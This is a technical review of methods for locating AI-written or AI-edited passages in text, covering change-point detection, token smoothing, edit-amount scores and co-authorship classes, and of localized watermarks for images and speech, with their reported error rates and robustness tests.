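Teja and colleagues trained and tested a token-level detector on 95,859 texts that mixed human and machine writing, along with six copies of each, altered with misspellings, invisible characters and similar tricks. The best version labelled 98.3% of tokens correctly. But it found only 46% of the machine-written spans, even though a match required an intersection over union (IoU) of just 0.3 between the predicted and actual spans. The commercial detector GPTZero found 22%.

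The gap between 98% and 46% comes from fragmented spans and short ones. Suppose the system misses three evenly spaced tokens in a machine-written span of 100. It has labelled 97% of the span correctly but split it into four pieces of about 24 tokens, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.3. Very short spans also count as much as long ones in the share of spans found, but they barely affect token accuracy. Requiring an IoU of 0.9 lowered the share found only to 37%, so the system outlined most of the spans it found almost exactly.

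### Finding where the scores change

Li and colleagues treat the sentence scores as a series of measurements over time and look for points where the average jumps. Statisticians call these change points, and other researchers apply similar tests to watermarked text. The weighted version of the method has four steps:

1. A detector scores each sentence, and the sentence receives a weight that grows with its length.
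2. For a stretch of text and a possible cut t, the program compares the weighted average scores on the two sides: W(t) = √(S_left · S_right / S_total) × |mean_left − mean_right|, where S is the sum of the weights. The square root favours cuts with plenty of text on both sides.
3. The program draws many random stretches and keeps those in which W exceeds a threshold somewhere. It takes the narrowest, which probably contains only one change, and cuts where W is largest. It then repeats the search on both sides of the cut.
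4. It rescores the resulting segments and sorts them into two groups. The higher-scoring group counts as machine-written. If it found no cut, it classifies the whole document.

The weights matter when sentences differ in length. Take six sentences with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5, of which a model wrote the last three. The final sentence has three tokens and the others have 20 each:

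| Cut after sentence | W with equal weights | W weighted by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | **2.42** |
| 4 | 0.95 | 2.08 |
| 5 | **1.10** | 2.05 |

With equal weights, the extreme score of a three-token sentence pulls the cut to the wrong place. Weighting by length finds the true boundary.

Li and colleagues tested the method on documents partly rewritten by models including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5. They measured errors with WindowDiff, which compares the numbers of predicted and true boundaries inside a sliding window. Lower scores are better. With one change per document, the weighted method scored 0.28 on stories, against 0.91 for classifying sentences separately. But on average it still placed 2.6 too many boundaries in a story and 1.7 too many in a news article. The length weights helped little in this test, where the equal-weight version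 scored almost the same, but they helped more when a document had several changes.

*LA-CPD* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, September 2026) added a requirement that a difference must persist. Its method gives credit to a cut when the six sentences before it and the six after it differ in average score, and penalizes each extra cut when choosing how many to make. On stories and news articles with passages by GPT-5.5, its overall sentence accuracy was 80%, compared with 75% for a weighted method similar to Li and colleagues' and 60% for judging each sentence alone. Removing the credit for persistent differences lowered accuracy to 72%.

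| Document | Accuracy, each sentence alone | Accuracy, LA-CPD | F1 on machine passages, LA-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly human | 40% | 91% | none to find |
| Human start, machine ending | 69% | 79% | 0.77 |
| Machine passage in the middle | 53% | 71% | 0.34 |
| Two machine passages | 67% | 75% | 0.56 |

An insertion with human text on both sides was the hardest case, and giving the program the true number of boundaries raised its F1 only to 0.46. Part of the difficulty is that every segment must have at least six sentences, so the method can't isolate a two-sentence insertion. It also allows at most three cuts, the most in any test document but far fewer than the 13.7 changes in the most mixed CoAuthor texts.

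### Smoothing the scores of single tokens

The method that Lu and colleagues published in July 2026 works on tokens rather than sentences. It assumes that each token has an unknown author, human or machine, that machine tokens score higher on average than human ones, and that the same author usually writes several tokens in a row. It averages each token's score with the scores of its neighbours up to k tokens away on each side. A token at distance r gets the weight (k + 1 − r)/(k + 1)², so nearer tokens count more.

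Lu and colleagues derive a limit on the expected squared error of the smoothed score:

error ≤ Δ²π² + 2κσ²/n

Δ is the gap between the average machine and human scores, and π is the share of the weight that falls on tokens by the other author. σ² is the variance of one token's score, κ measures how strongly neighbouring scores depend on each other, and n is the effective number of tokens in the average. The first term grows when the window crosses a boundary, and the second shrinks as the window widens. With k = 7, the 15 tokens in the window count as about 12 equally weighted ones. For a token three places from a boundary, 16% of the weight falls on tokens across the boundary, compared with 27% if all 15 had equal weight.

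No single width suits a whole document, so the program chooses one for each token. It starts with a narrow window and computes a range of plausible values for the average score. It then widens the window as long as all the ranges so far share at least one value. The window grows in the middle of a long passage but stays small near a boundary, where the ranges soon conflict. The program then picks the threshold that splits the document's smoothed scores into the two most compact groups. The proof that this method works nearly as well as the best fixed width assumes that scores are independent once the authors are known, which is only roughly true of real text.

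The method needs no token labels. The main experiments use token scores from AdaDetectGPT, a detector with a learned scoring function. On the essays with fairly frequent switches between human and AI writing, single-token scores had a ranking rate of 54% to 57%, and smoothing them with adaptive windows raised it to between 68% and 78%.

For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues took 100 human-written texts each from collections of stories, news and essays. They cut each text into blocks of four sentences, kept a random number of sentences at the start of each block and had a model write the rest. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a second test, authorship could switch at any sentence boundary, in runs that averaged about two sentences. A third test used CoAuthor. The table gives the ranking rate used earlier, usually called AUC, calculated within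 each document. Each figure is a median over documents, and the ranges cover the nine combinations of model and text type.

| Method | Unit | Four-sentence blocks | Irregular switches | CoAuthor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | token | 0.84–0.89 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa, a trained classifier | token | 0.74–0.83 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.49 |
| SegFormer | sentence | 0.62–0.89 | 0.59–0.87 | 0.52 |
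| SenPred, a sentence classifier | sentence | 0.53–0.77 | 0.52–0.73 | 0.69 |
| TriBERT, a boundary detector | segment | 0.71–0.78 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.70 |
| PaLD | sentence | not tested | not tested | 0.67 |

Lu and colleagues' method was best in eight of the nine combinations with regular blocks and seven of the nine with irregular switches. Much of its lead over sentence-level methods on CoAuthor may come from edits inside sentences, where a single score for the sentence must be wrong for some tokens. The trained systems were also at a disadvantage because Lu and colleagues trained them on restaurant and business reviews continued by GPT-5-nano. The comparison is fair for someone who doesn't know the source of a suspicious document, but it doesn't show how well these systems perform with suitable training data.

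AUC measures only the ranking, and a user also needs a threshold. In the paper's example, GPT-5 continued half of a famous computer science abstract. The program marked all 87 machine tokens and 12 of the 129 human ones. One abstract can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates a good result.

### Unfamiliar models, subjects and patterns

Changing only the generator reduces detection modestly. When Teja and colleagues trained Info-Mask on two of their three generators and tested it on the third, it found between 40% and 44% of the spans, compared with 46% after training on all three. However, the unseen texts were constructed in the same way as the training texts, and two of the generators were versions of GPT-4.

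Detectors lose more accuracy when the text differs more from the text they were fitted to. Lei and colleagues fitted their detector to stories partly written by GPT-4o, and it labelled 83% of sentences correctly on stories of this kind. Its accuracy was 80% on reviews, 72% on scientific abstracts and 62% on Wikipedia articles. On texts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy was 60% to 75%, depending on the subject. On texts by the older GPT-2, it was 48% to 56%, about the same as guessing. Yang and colleagues also found that their method's advantage became less consistent when the generator, subject and document type changed together.

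Fine-tuning seems to help while the new text resembles the training data, and probability scores degrade less when it doesn't. This would explain why HACo-Det and Lu and colleagues seem to disagree about training. Fine-tuned models did better across subjects than probability-based methods in HACo-Det, where all the texts came from one automatic pipeline. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a trained DeBERTa classifier was at chance on CoAuthor, which differs from its training data in subject, generator and the way people worked with the model. The low F1 of probability-based methods in HACo-Det also fits the weakness of single-token scores without smoothing.

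Frequent switching between human and AI text mainly hurts methods that pool neighbouring text. Zeng and colleagues' best classifier did about equally well at every run length when it judged each sentence alone. But when Lu and colleagues shortened their blocks from 16 sentences to two, the AUC of their adaptive-window method on stories fell from 0.95 to 0.72, slightly below the 0.76 of a fixed 15-token window.

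### Wholly human documents

For a writer who did not use a language model, the most important figure is how often a detector flags at least one sentence in a document written entirely by a person. Researchers seldom publish this rate, and the design of some methods makes it higher than their accuracy scores suggest.

PaLD marks at least one sentence as machine-written in every text, including those written entirely by people, because its search requires at least one sentence in both the human and machine-written groups. On human stories of ten sentences, it labelled 90% of sentences correctly, which Lei and colleagues note is the best possible score under that rule. PaLD can therefore help find the machine-written part of a document already known to be mixed, but it can't show that a document is mixed.

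Yang and colleagues report that LA-CPD correctly labelled 90.7% of the sentences in wholly human documents. They don't report the share of those documents with at least one sentence wrongly marked as AI-written, but it can be roughly estimated from how the method works. LA-CPD marks nothing if it finds no cut, and otherwise marks some segments but never the whole document, so the 9.3% of sentences it wrongly marked must be spread over more than 9.3% of the documents. If a false passage typically covers a third of the text, about 28% of human documents contain one. Judging each sentence alone, with the same scores, wrongly marked 60% of the sentences, so few human documents would have been left unmarked.

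LA-CPD labels every text without cuts as human, including one that a model wrote from beginning to end. The test documents include no fully machine-written text, so the 80% overall accuracy doesn't reflect this failure. Li and colleagues avoid this error by classifying the whole document when they find no change. But once their method finds a cut, it normally labels one side as machine-written, even if a human author moved from a lively introduction to a formulaic description of methods.

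Lu and colleagues ran their website on the original version of the computer science abstract, and it marked nothing. But the threshold rule in the paper divides the tokens into two groups unless their smoothed scores are all equal, so it would mark part of almost any human text. The website must therefore apply some further check, and a test on one abstract is little evidence of how often that check fails.

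## Text rewritten or polished by AI

Methods that look for machine-written spans break down when somebody writes a draft and asks a language model to improve it. Take this invented draft:

> The council shut the pool because it cost too much. But nobody asked the schools, and they used it every day. So now four hundred kids have nowhere to learn to swim.

A model might return this:

> The council closed the pool because of its cost, without consulting the schools that relied on it daily. Four hundred children now have nowhere to learn to swim.

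The facts, the argument and the order of the points come from the writer, and half of the 32 words in the new version were already in the draft, in the same order. A localizer that marked only the model's words would have to switch between human and machine labels 12 times. Those labels would still be misleading. "Closed" is the model's word for a closure the writer had reported. "The schools" comes from the draft, but the model put it in a new clause that blames the council, while the draft blamed nobody in particular.

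*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) calls AI-polished text homogeneous mixed text, as opposed to heterogeneous text, where every token has one author and a boundary exists. The person and the model both contributed to every sentence of a polished text, so the paper argues that labelling single words or sentences makes little sense. Instead of looking for a boundary, researchers have tried scoring how much a model changed the text and classifying the kind of help the writer had.

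### A score for the amount of editing

EditLens scores a text from 0 to 1. Its training target comes from pairs of texts:

1. The researchers collected reviews, stories, news and educational articles that people wrote before 2022. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited them, following instructions from a list of 303.
2. A program converted each original and its edited version into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The distance d between them is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
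3. The target is 0 if d is at most 0.03, 1 if d is at least 0.15, and (d − 0.03)/0.12 in between.
4. A language model with 24 billion parameters learned to predict which of four bands the target falls in, using the edited text alone. The score is the average of the bands, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

The two thresholds determine what the score means. The researchers set the lower one by inspecting small edits, such as an added comma, and judging which left the authorship entirely human. They set the upper one where it best separated the heaviest edits from texts a model had written from scratch. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.09 and does not mean that a model wrote half of the words. A score of 1 means that the text differs from the draft about as much as a freshly generated text would, even if every idea came from the writer.

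Distance in meaning is also not the same as the amount of rewording. Thai and colleagues ran nine standard commands from the writing assistant Grammarly on human-written texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while the commands to summarize and to add detail produced the highest. A summary that contains only the author's own points can therefore score higher than a version that rewords every sentence.

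To check the distance measure, three people compared two edited versions of each of 100 texts and chose the more heavily edited one. With the measure included as a fourth judge, agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.50 to 0.55 when ties counted. People agree only moderately on the quantity that the model learns to predict.

EditLens sorted test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram, another commercial detector. The gap was widest on edited texts, where EditLens had an F1 score of 87%, GPTZero 51% and Pangram 43%. Three of the paper's four authors work for Pangram's developer, and EditLens was trained on texts made in the same way as the test texts. Its average F1 fell from 90% to 87% on emails and to 85% on texts from another AI model, neither of which was represented in its training data. A single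 AI edit raised the average EditLens score of human texts by 0.38 but lowered that of AI-written texts by only 0.05, which suggests that the score responds to AI wording and not to editing in general.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) provides an outside test of EditLens. Three open models produced 273,420 edited versions of about 1,000 human documents. At a 5% false-positive rate, a smaller version of EditLens caught 91% of the edited texts, though the editing instructions came from EditLens's own collection. It was weaker at separating edited texts from fully generated ones, with an AUC of 0.85. A simple classifier using 14 measures of style reached an AUC of 0.98 on that task but only 0.80 at separating edited texts from human ones.

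The style measures help explain the difference. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it used its words more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered the entropy. Its largest effect was to reduce the share of content words, a measure that helps little in recognizing generated text. On these measures, editing seems to change text differently than generation does, so a single scale from "human" to "AI" can't fully describe edited text.

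A single score also doesn't show how the edits are spread. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren et al., 2026) splits the score S into the share of words edited, Q, and the average size of those edits, M, so that S = Q × M. S is 0.20 both when a model lightly changes 80% of the words (M = 0.25) and when it heavily rewrites 25% of them (M = 0.8). The training labels come from aligning each edited text with its source, so deleted words, which are absent from the edited text, get no label. An unchanged word gets 0, an inserted word gets 1, and a replaced word gets a value that rises as its meaning in context moves away from the original.

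MixDetect was trained on EditLens's data, which makes the 0.91 rank correlation between their overall scores less surprising. It separates edited from unedited words fairly well (an AUC of 0.885), but its estimates of how much each replaced word changed are rough (a correlation of 0.38). On texts that models had polished to different degrees, heavier requests mostly raised Q and barely changed M, so the models seem to have changed more words rather than changing each word more.

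### Classes by kind of help

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, published in November, object to continuous scores. They argue that AI involvement is a property of the writing process and that a detector's output doesn't map onto a single scale of it. They use four classes instead, defined by the instructions that the model received:

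| Class | What the model could do | What comes from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Nothing | Everything |
| Low AI involvement | Reword one sentence at a time, without merging or splitting | Content and structure |
| High AI involvement | Restructure sentences and paragraphs, keeping the facts | Content |
| Fully AI | Expand a short opening into a full text | The topic or opening |

The two classes differ in whether the model changed the discourse structure, meaning how the text organizes its points. The pool paragraph fits neither class well. The model merged two sentences, which rules out the low class, but it kept the order of the argument.

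A classifier trained on versions by GPT-4o correctly classified 98% of news texts but only 73% of introductions to scientific papers. Among the introductions, the low class was the hardest to identify, with an F1 of 0.60. For versions by Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was 97% on news texts and 93% on introductions.

In this dataset, the classes largely correspond to the amount of change. A threshold on the number of word or character edits separated the low class from the high one in 90% to 99% of cases. Categories based on EditLens's similarity thresholds matched the class labels for only about 48% of the news texts, but after the researchers recalibrated the thresholds, the match rose to 96% for GPT-4o and 93% for Claude. The two approaches would differ more on texts that a model had reordered without rewording, or reworded heavily without reordering. The instructions used here seem to produce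 few such texts.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the classifier against DIPPER, a program that paraphrases text to evade detection. Accuracy on the GPT-4o news texts fell from 98% to 77% when the test included texts paraphrased once, and adding paraphrases to the training data brought it back to 95%. The paraphrased texts keep their original labels, so a lightly polished article still counts as "low AI involvement" after DIPPER has rewritten it. This fits poorly with defining the classes by how a text was written.

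*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) divides texts differently, according to who created them and who edited them. The largest comparison of such schemes was a 2025 competition at PAN, a series of shared tests in text forensics. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe its second subtask, which used six kinds of collaboration and 502,335 texts, 140,756 of them for the final test. Of 22 submissions, the best had an average recall of 64% across the six classes and an F1 of 65%. The organizers' baseline scored 48% on both. These are the winner's results by class:

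| True class | Test texts | Correctly labelled | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34,509 | 63% | Human, then AI-polished (33%) |
| Human, then AI-polished | 43,154 | 85% | AI-written, then disguised by AI (6%) |
| AI-written, then disguised by AI | 25,234 | 68% | Human, then AI-polished (24%) |
| Begun by a person, continued by AI | 22,802 | 74% | AI-written, then disguised by AI (13%) |
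| Passages by both, deeply mixed | 12,500 | 95% | Human, then AI-polished (2%) |
| AI-written, then edited by a person | 2,557 | 2% | Human, then AI-polished (39%) |

The deeply mixed texts, which do contain boundaries, were the easiest to classify, though all the test examples came from one collection. The most damaging confusion is between human and polished writing. The winning system labelled a third of the wholly human texts as polished, and a fifth of the texts it labelled polished were wholly human. The seventh-ranked system erred in the other direction, recognizing 88% of human texts but only 69% of polished ones. The near-total failure on AI text edited by a person is partly due to that class making up only 0.5% of the training set.

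Results also depended on the kind of writing. The winner was right on 97% of the texts in one collection of peer reviews but on only 40% of a varied set of emails, letters, software documentation and other texts, which is a better guide to everyday use.

### Lightly corrected writing

Someone who asks a chatbot to fix the commas in an essay has used AI, but the label "AI-generated" would suggest to readers that AI wrote the essay. Whether such a label is a false positive depends on the definition of AI-generated text, and *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) notes that datasets often set their own criteria, sometimes without stating them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* that detectors struggled with subtle AI revisions.

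Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, measured how often detectors flag AI-polished texts. They had models polish 300 human texts to different degrees. The detector GLTR flagged 7% of the untouched texts, 41% after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" edits, and 27% when the model was told to change only 1% of the words. Among commercial detectors, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of texts after extremely minor edits by Llama 2 7B, Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero flagged 65%.

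Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and Bevendorff and colleagues note that detectors more often flag text polished by small, older models. Such models may also change more than the instruction allows. The commercial figures are therefore probably near the high end, and they apply to the products as they were in early 2025.

The choice of polishing model also mattered in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), which used general-purpose models as detectors. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 0.8% of unpolished human articles. After Llama 3 70B polished them, GPT-4o flagged about 5% at the 10% polishing setting and 13% at 25%. After Mistral polished them at the 25% setting, it flagged under 3%.

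People writing in a second language have particular reason to use a grammar tool, but there is less evidence about them. The PAN test included essays by college students in Asia who were learning English, along with some by native speakers. The winner labelled 81% of this collection correctly, compared with 74% overall. The collection included polished and AI-written versions as well as the 5,843 human originals, so the winner could have mislabelled anywhere from none of the originals to 33% of them, if every error fell on the originals. The 81% figure also doesn't show whether learners fare worse than native speakers.

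A continuous score is a partial remedy, because an institution that permits proofreading can set its threshold above the scores that proofreading usually produces, as Thai and colleagues propose. This works only if proofreading scores stay low, and human and polished writing are hardest to tell apart at the low end of the scale.

### Different histories, similar words

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, argues that better detectors won't solve the underlying problem. He imagines two researchers. One has a language model construct an argument and accepts it without examining it. The other develops and tests the same argument in a long dialogue with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and receive identical text. A detector given only the text must classify both the same way, however many categories it has.

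A model worded both texts, so a score for AI wording could be accurate for both. But the score can't measure how much thinking the person did, which is often what a teacher or reviewer wants to know.

A related problem affects the wording itself, because some people naturally write the way a model polishes. Two people will hardly ever produce the same 500 words independently, but a detector can confuse texts that merely share the features it relies on. Thai and colleagues' mathematics makes the consequence clear. The best possible prediction for a text y is

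f(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y]

where X is the unknown draft, Y is the final text and Δ is the amount of change between them. This is an average over all the drafts that could have led to y. Suppose that, among texts that look alike to the detector, 70% are untouched human writing with a target of 0, and 30% are heavy rewrites with a target of 0.8. The ideal score for all of them is 0.24, which suggests light editing, although none of them was lightly edited. The ideal score also depends on how common AI use is, so the same essay should score lower in a group where almost nobody uses AI.

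Las Vergnas also reports a few trials in which Pangram labelled the segments containing unchanged sentences differently in different versions of a text. The trials are too few to give an error rate, but they are a reason to doubt that a sentence will keep the same label when the text around it is edited. He recommends keeping successive drafts and records of the dialogue with the AI as evidence of how someone worked.

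Estimates for large collections can still be useful, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose a detector flags 80% of pages that AI wrote or edited and 2% of human pages. If it flags 10% of a sample, then the true share of AI pages, π, satisfies 0.10 = 0.80π + 0.02(1 − π), which gives π = 10.3%. In a sample of 100,000 pages, the detector misses about 2,050 AI pages and wrongly flags about 1,800 human ones, so it flags 10,000 pages when the true number of AI pages is about 10,260. However, any one flag has an 18% chance of being wrong.

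According to Relevant Audience, a marketing site, Pew Research Center ran almost half a million webpages through a detector and reported in August 2026 that about 10% showed signs of AI authorship or editing. Pew cautioned that the result describes large collections and can't be used to label any single document.

Such estimates depend on knowing the detector's error rates for the kind of text being studied. If the detector in the example flagged 7% of human pages, the same 10% would mean that AI had touched only about 4% of the sample. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate by running the detector on pages from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since nearly every flag there is a false alarm. A rise over time is more reliable than the level in any one year, if the detector's error rates stay the same.

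## Watermarks that show which part of an image or recording is AI-made

The detectors described so far rely on traces that AI tools leave by accident. The developer of an image or speech generator can also deliberately hide a watermark in everything the generator makes. With a localized watermark, software can check each region of a file separately, and finding the watermark in one region is good evidence that the generator made that region.

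Failing to find a watermark is weak evidence that a file has no AI edits, because the edit may come from a tool that adds no watermark, or cropping or recompression may have destroyed the signal. Suppose that 30% of AI edits come from tools that add a watermark, and that a detector finds 90% of these watermarks and wrongly reports a watermark in 0.1% of genuine files. If a file has an even chance of containing an AI edit, detecting a watermark raises that probability to 99.6%, while a negative result lowers it only to 42%.

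### Marking an image pixel by pixel

Older image watermarks gave one answer for the whole picture, and detection failed as the marked area shrank. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, trained two networks that work on individual pixels instead. The embedder of their Watermark Anything Model (WAM) hides a 32-bit message, which could identify the AI tool:

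1. An encoder compresses the image, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, into a 32 by 32 grid.
2. A table supplies a list of numbers for each bit of the message. The embedder averages these lists and attaches the result to every position in the grid.
3. A decoder turns the grid into a pattern δ as large as the image.
4. The embedder adds the pattern to the image: x_marked = x + α · JND(x) · δ. JND(x) estimates the smallest change that a person would notice at each pixel, so the pattern is stronger in textured areas than in a clear sky. α sets the overall strength.

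For every pixel, the extractor returns a score for whether the pixel carries the watermark and an estimate of each of the 32 bits. The pixels that score above a threshold form the map. To read the message, the program averages the estimates for each bit over those pixels and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

A picture can also contain regions from several tools, each with its own message. In that case, the program reads a message from every marked pixel and groups the pixels with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of messages in advance. It links pixels whose messages differ by at most one bit. In the tests, a group needed about 1,000 pixels, or 1.5% of the image, to count as a cluster.

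Training has two phases. In the first, a program pastes part of the marked image into the unmarked original, using a random mask, and then crops, rotates, recompresses or otherwise alters the result. The extractor has to recover both the mask and the message. At this stage the watermark is still plainly visible, and the extractor can't separate several messages in one image. The second phase adds the JND adjustment and puts up to three messages in separate areas of one image. Sander and colleagues tested the extractor after each phase on images with five messages, each in a square covering 10% of the picture. After the first, it found 1.05 messages on average and got 62% of the bits right, where guessing would give 50%. After the second, it found 4.95 and got 98% right.

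With a single marked region covering 10% of the image, WAM recovered 31 of the 32 bits on average. When the researchers cropped the image to a quarter of its area and enlarged it again, WAM recovered about 25 bits, which random guessing would match or beat about once in a thousand tries. In the test with five messages, the IoU was still 0.85 after a horizontal flip and a contrast change, but WAM failed when JPEG compression was added.

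WAM's classification of a whole image is cruder than its map of the watermarked pixels. Sander and colleagues classified an image as watermarked if more than 7% of its pixels were, a threshold that kept false alarms on genuine photographs to 0.04%. Half of the edits in the Inpainting Exchange test covered less than about 4% of the image, so this rule would classify those images as unmarked even if WAM's map outlined the edits perfectly.

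### Locating the mark before reading it

Averaging message predictions from individual pixels is unreliable when only a few pixels carry the mark. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask Image Watermarking*, therefore use one network to predict which region is marked and another to read the message. Their system, called MaskMark in the paper and MaskWM in later work, sets all pixels outside the predicted region to zero before passing the image to the second network.

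During training, the program picks a mask for each image, which may be the whole frame, a rectangle, an irregular shape or the outline of an object. It keeps the watermark inside the mask, restores the original pixels outside it, and distorts the result. The locating network receives the distorted image and learns to reproduce the mask. The reading network receives only the pixels inside the true mask, so unmarked content can't interfere with it. When the researchers skipped the locating step and gave the reading network the whole image, accuracy on small regions dropped significantly.

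One variant, MaskMark-D, marks the whole image. The other, MaskMark-ED, also gives the mask to the embedder, which learns to concentrate the signal inside it. MaskMark-ED suits AI editing tools that need to mark only their own changes, and it was better at reading messages from small regions. Hu and colleagues report that almost all bits were correct when 5% of the image carried the mark. Training took 20 hours on one graphics card and used about a fifteenth of the computation WAM needed.

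*Where is the Watermark* (Bulychev, 2026) produces a map differently, by embedding the signal in separate blocks so that a detector can show how the signal is distributed across the image.

### Marking speech sample by sample

AudioSeal watermarks recordings so that the AI-made parts can be located, as WAM does for images. In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) train a generator that takes a waveform s and returns a quiet signal δ of the same length, so that the marked recording is s + δ. Training penalizes δ where it is loud relative to the speech at the same time and frequency, because louder sounds at similar frequencies hide it from a listener.

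A detector then gives each sample of the recording, of which there are 16,000 per second, a score D_t between 0 and 1. To teach it where the watermark starts and stops, the program cuts holes in the marked training clips. It picks five stretches of 0.1 seconds in each one-second clip. A stretch gets its original, unmarked sound back with a probability of 40%, becomes silent with a probability of 20%, takes sound from another recording with a probability of 20%, and otherwise stays as it is. With y_t = 1 for marked samples and 0 for the rest, training minimizes

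L = −(1/T) Σ [ y_t log D_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − D_t) ]

over the T samples of the clip. Every wrongly labelled sample adds to the loss, so the detector can't succeed by recognizing the clip as a whole.

When one second of a ten-second recording carried the watermark, AudioSeal's predicted stretch overlapped the true one with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.99. WavMark, an earlier system that slides a one-second window along the recording, reached 0.35. However, AudioSeal's default test for a complete recording averages the scores and reports a watermark only if the average exceeds 0.5. The marked second would bring the average to only about 0.1, so this test would label the recording unmarked. A user who wants to check single words needs the sample-level output.

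Trace-based localizers often mistake codec processing for an edit, a problem that watermarks avoid. San Roman and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to separate speech partly generated by the Voicebox model from real speech that had only been through a vocoder, a program that rebuilds sound from a compressed description. The classifier was right 70% of the time when Voicebox had filled in 30% of the frames. AudioSeal was right every time, because only the Voicebox recordings carried its mark. This advantage depends on the marking policy, since a tool that marked everything it decoded would also mark the unedited words.

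The researchers also altered 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked recordings and measured how often AudioSeal told them apart:

| Change to the recording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, MP3 or AAC compression | 100% |
| Played 1.25 times as fast | 99% |
| Neural codec (EnCodec) | 98% |
| White noise | 91% |
| High-pass filter, which removes low frequencies | 61% |

After the high-pass filter, AudioSeal wrongly flagged 60% of the unmarked recordings. The other figures make AudioSeal look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose the best detection threshold for each change separately. The researchers also marked each recording from beginning to end, so the table doesn't show whether AudioSeal can still locate a single marked word after these changes.

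AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message that identifies the version of the generator, though reading this message is harder than detecting the watermark. Averaged over all the changes, the system detected the watermark and named the right version among 10,000 candidates for 56% of recordings.

### How the marks stand up to ordinary changes

WAM's and MaskWM's developers designed their own tests of these methods. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, September 2026) compares five methods on 800 images from four datasets, with 55 kinds of change. WAM and MaskWM are designed to mark regions. The researchers adapted the other three, OmniGuard, TrustMark and PixelSeal, by confining their signal to one region. That region covered 9% to 15% of the image on average, depending on the dataset.

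The messages range from 32 to 256 bits, so the share of correct bits isn't a fair comparison. Random guessing gets at least 19 of 32 bits right (59%) about one time in five, but at least 60% of 256 bits less than once in a thousand. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the probability p that guessing would do at least as well as the decoder, and report −log₁₀(p) as an evidence score. They use a score of 3, where p is one in a thousand, as a reference level.

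On unaltered images, MaskWM scored 17.1, PixelSeal 6.7 and WAM 3.4. These are MaskWM's scores after various changes:

| Change to the image | Evidence score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1 |
| Colour changes, blur, noise or compression | 11.5–15.3 |
| Mirrored left to right | 12.4 |
| Cropping, rotation and similar changes, on average | 5.1 |
| Mirrored top to bottom | under 0.5 |
| Compressed, cropped and darkened in succession | under 0.5 |
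| Content from another photograph pasted in at a random place | 8.8–16.0 |
| AI inpainting at a random place | near 0 |
| The same inpainting, with the rest of the image restored | 14.6–17.5 |
| Marked region itself replaced | under 1 |

PixelSeal stayed above 3 after most changes to colour and sharpness but not after added noise. WAM, OmniGuard and TrustMark fell below 3 on average in every group of such changes. Yao and colleagues conclude that none of the five is ready for reliable use.

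WAM may have done poorly partly because the benchmark seems to have tested a much fainter version of its watermark. WAM recovered 70% of the bits from unaltered images in the benchmark, against 97% for 10% regions in its developers' test. PSNR measures how close a marked image is to the original, and marking only a tenth of the picture should raise it by 10 decibels. MaskWM's PSNR rose by that amount, from 39.5 on fully marked images in its own paper to 49.5 in the benchmark. WAM's rose from about 39 to 62.5. The extra 13 decibels mean that the squared changes to the marked pixels were about twenty times smaller.

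Rotating or cropping an image can make a watermark decoder fail, because the decoder relies on the pattern being in roughly the position and orientation it had in training. Yao and colleagues tested SyncSeal, a second hidden signal that lets software estimate and undo the distortion. It raised MaskWM's average score after geometric changes from 5.1 to 10.9. But it noticeably reduced the marked images' fidelity to the originals by the usual measures, did not help with images flipped top to bottom, and lowered PixelSeal's score even on unaltered images.

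### A map without a message

When images were flipped vertically, MaskWM still outlined the watermarked region as accurately as before, with an IoU of 0.90, but it read the message bits no better than chance. A network can locate the watermark just by recognizing its kind of pattern in a patch, but reading the message also depends on how the pattern is arranged, which the flip reverses.

A more worrying result from the benchmark is that MaskWM and WAM still outlined the marked region after the researchers had replaced it. MaskWM's IoU was 0.67 and WAM's was 0.70 when the replacement came from another photograph, and the figures were 0.78 and 0.91 when it was generated by inpainting. The pixels that carried the watermark were gone, so an accurate map of the watermark would have been empty. WAM also outlined the region much better after its replacement than in the unaltered images, where its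 IoU was 0.29. The networks were probably reacting to the inserted content itself, much as some speech localizers react to joins. Yao and colleagues instead take the results as a sign that the methods can locate the region even when the message is lost.

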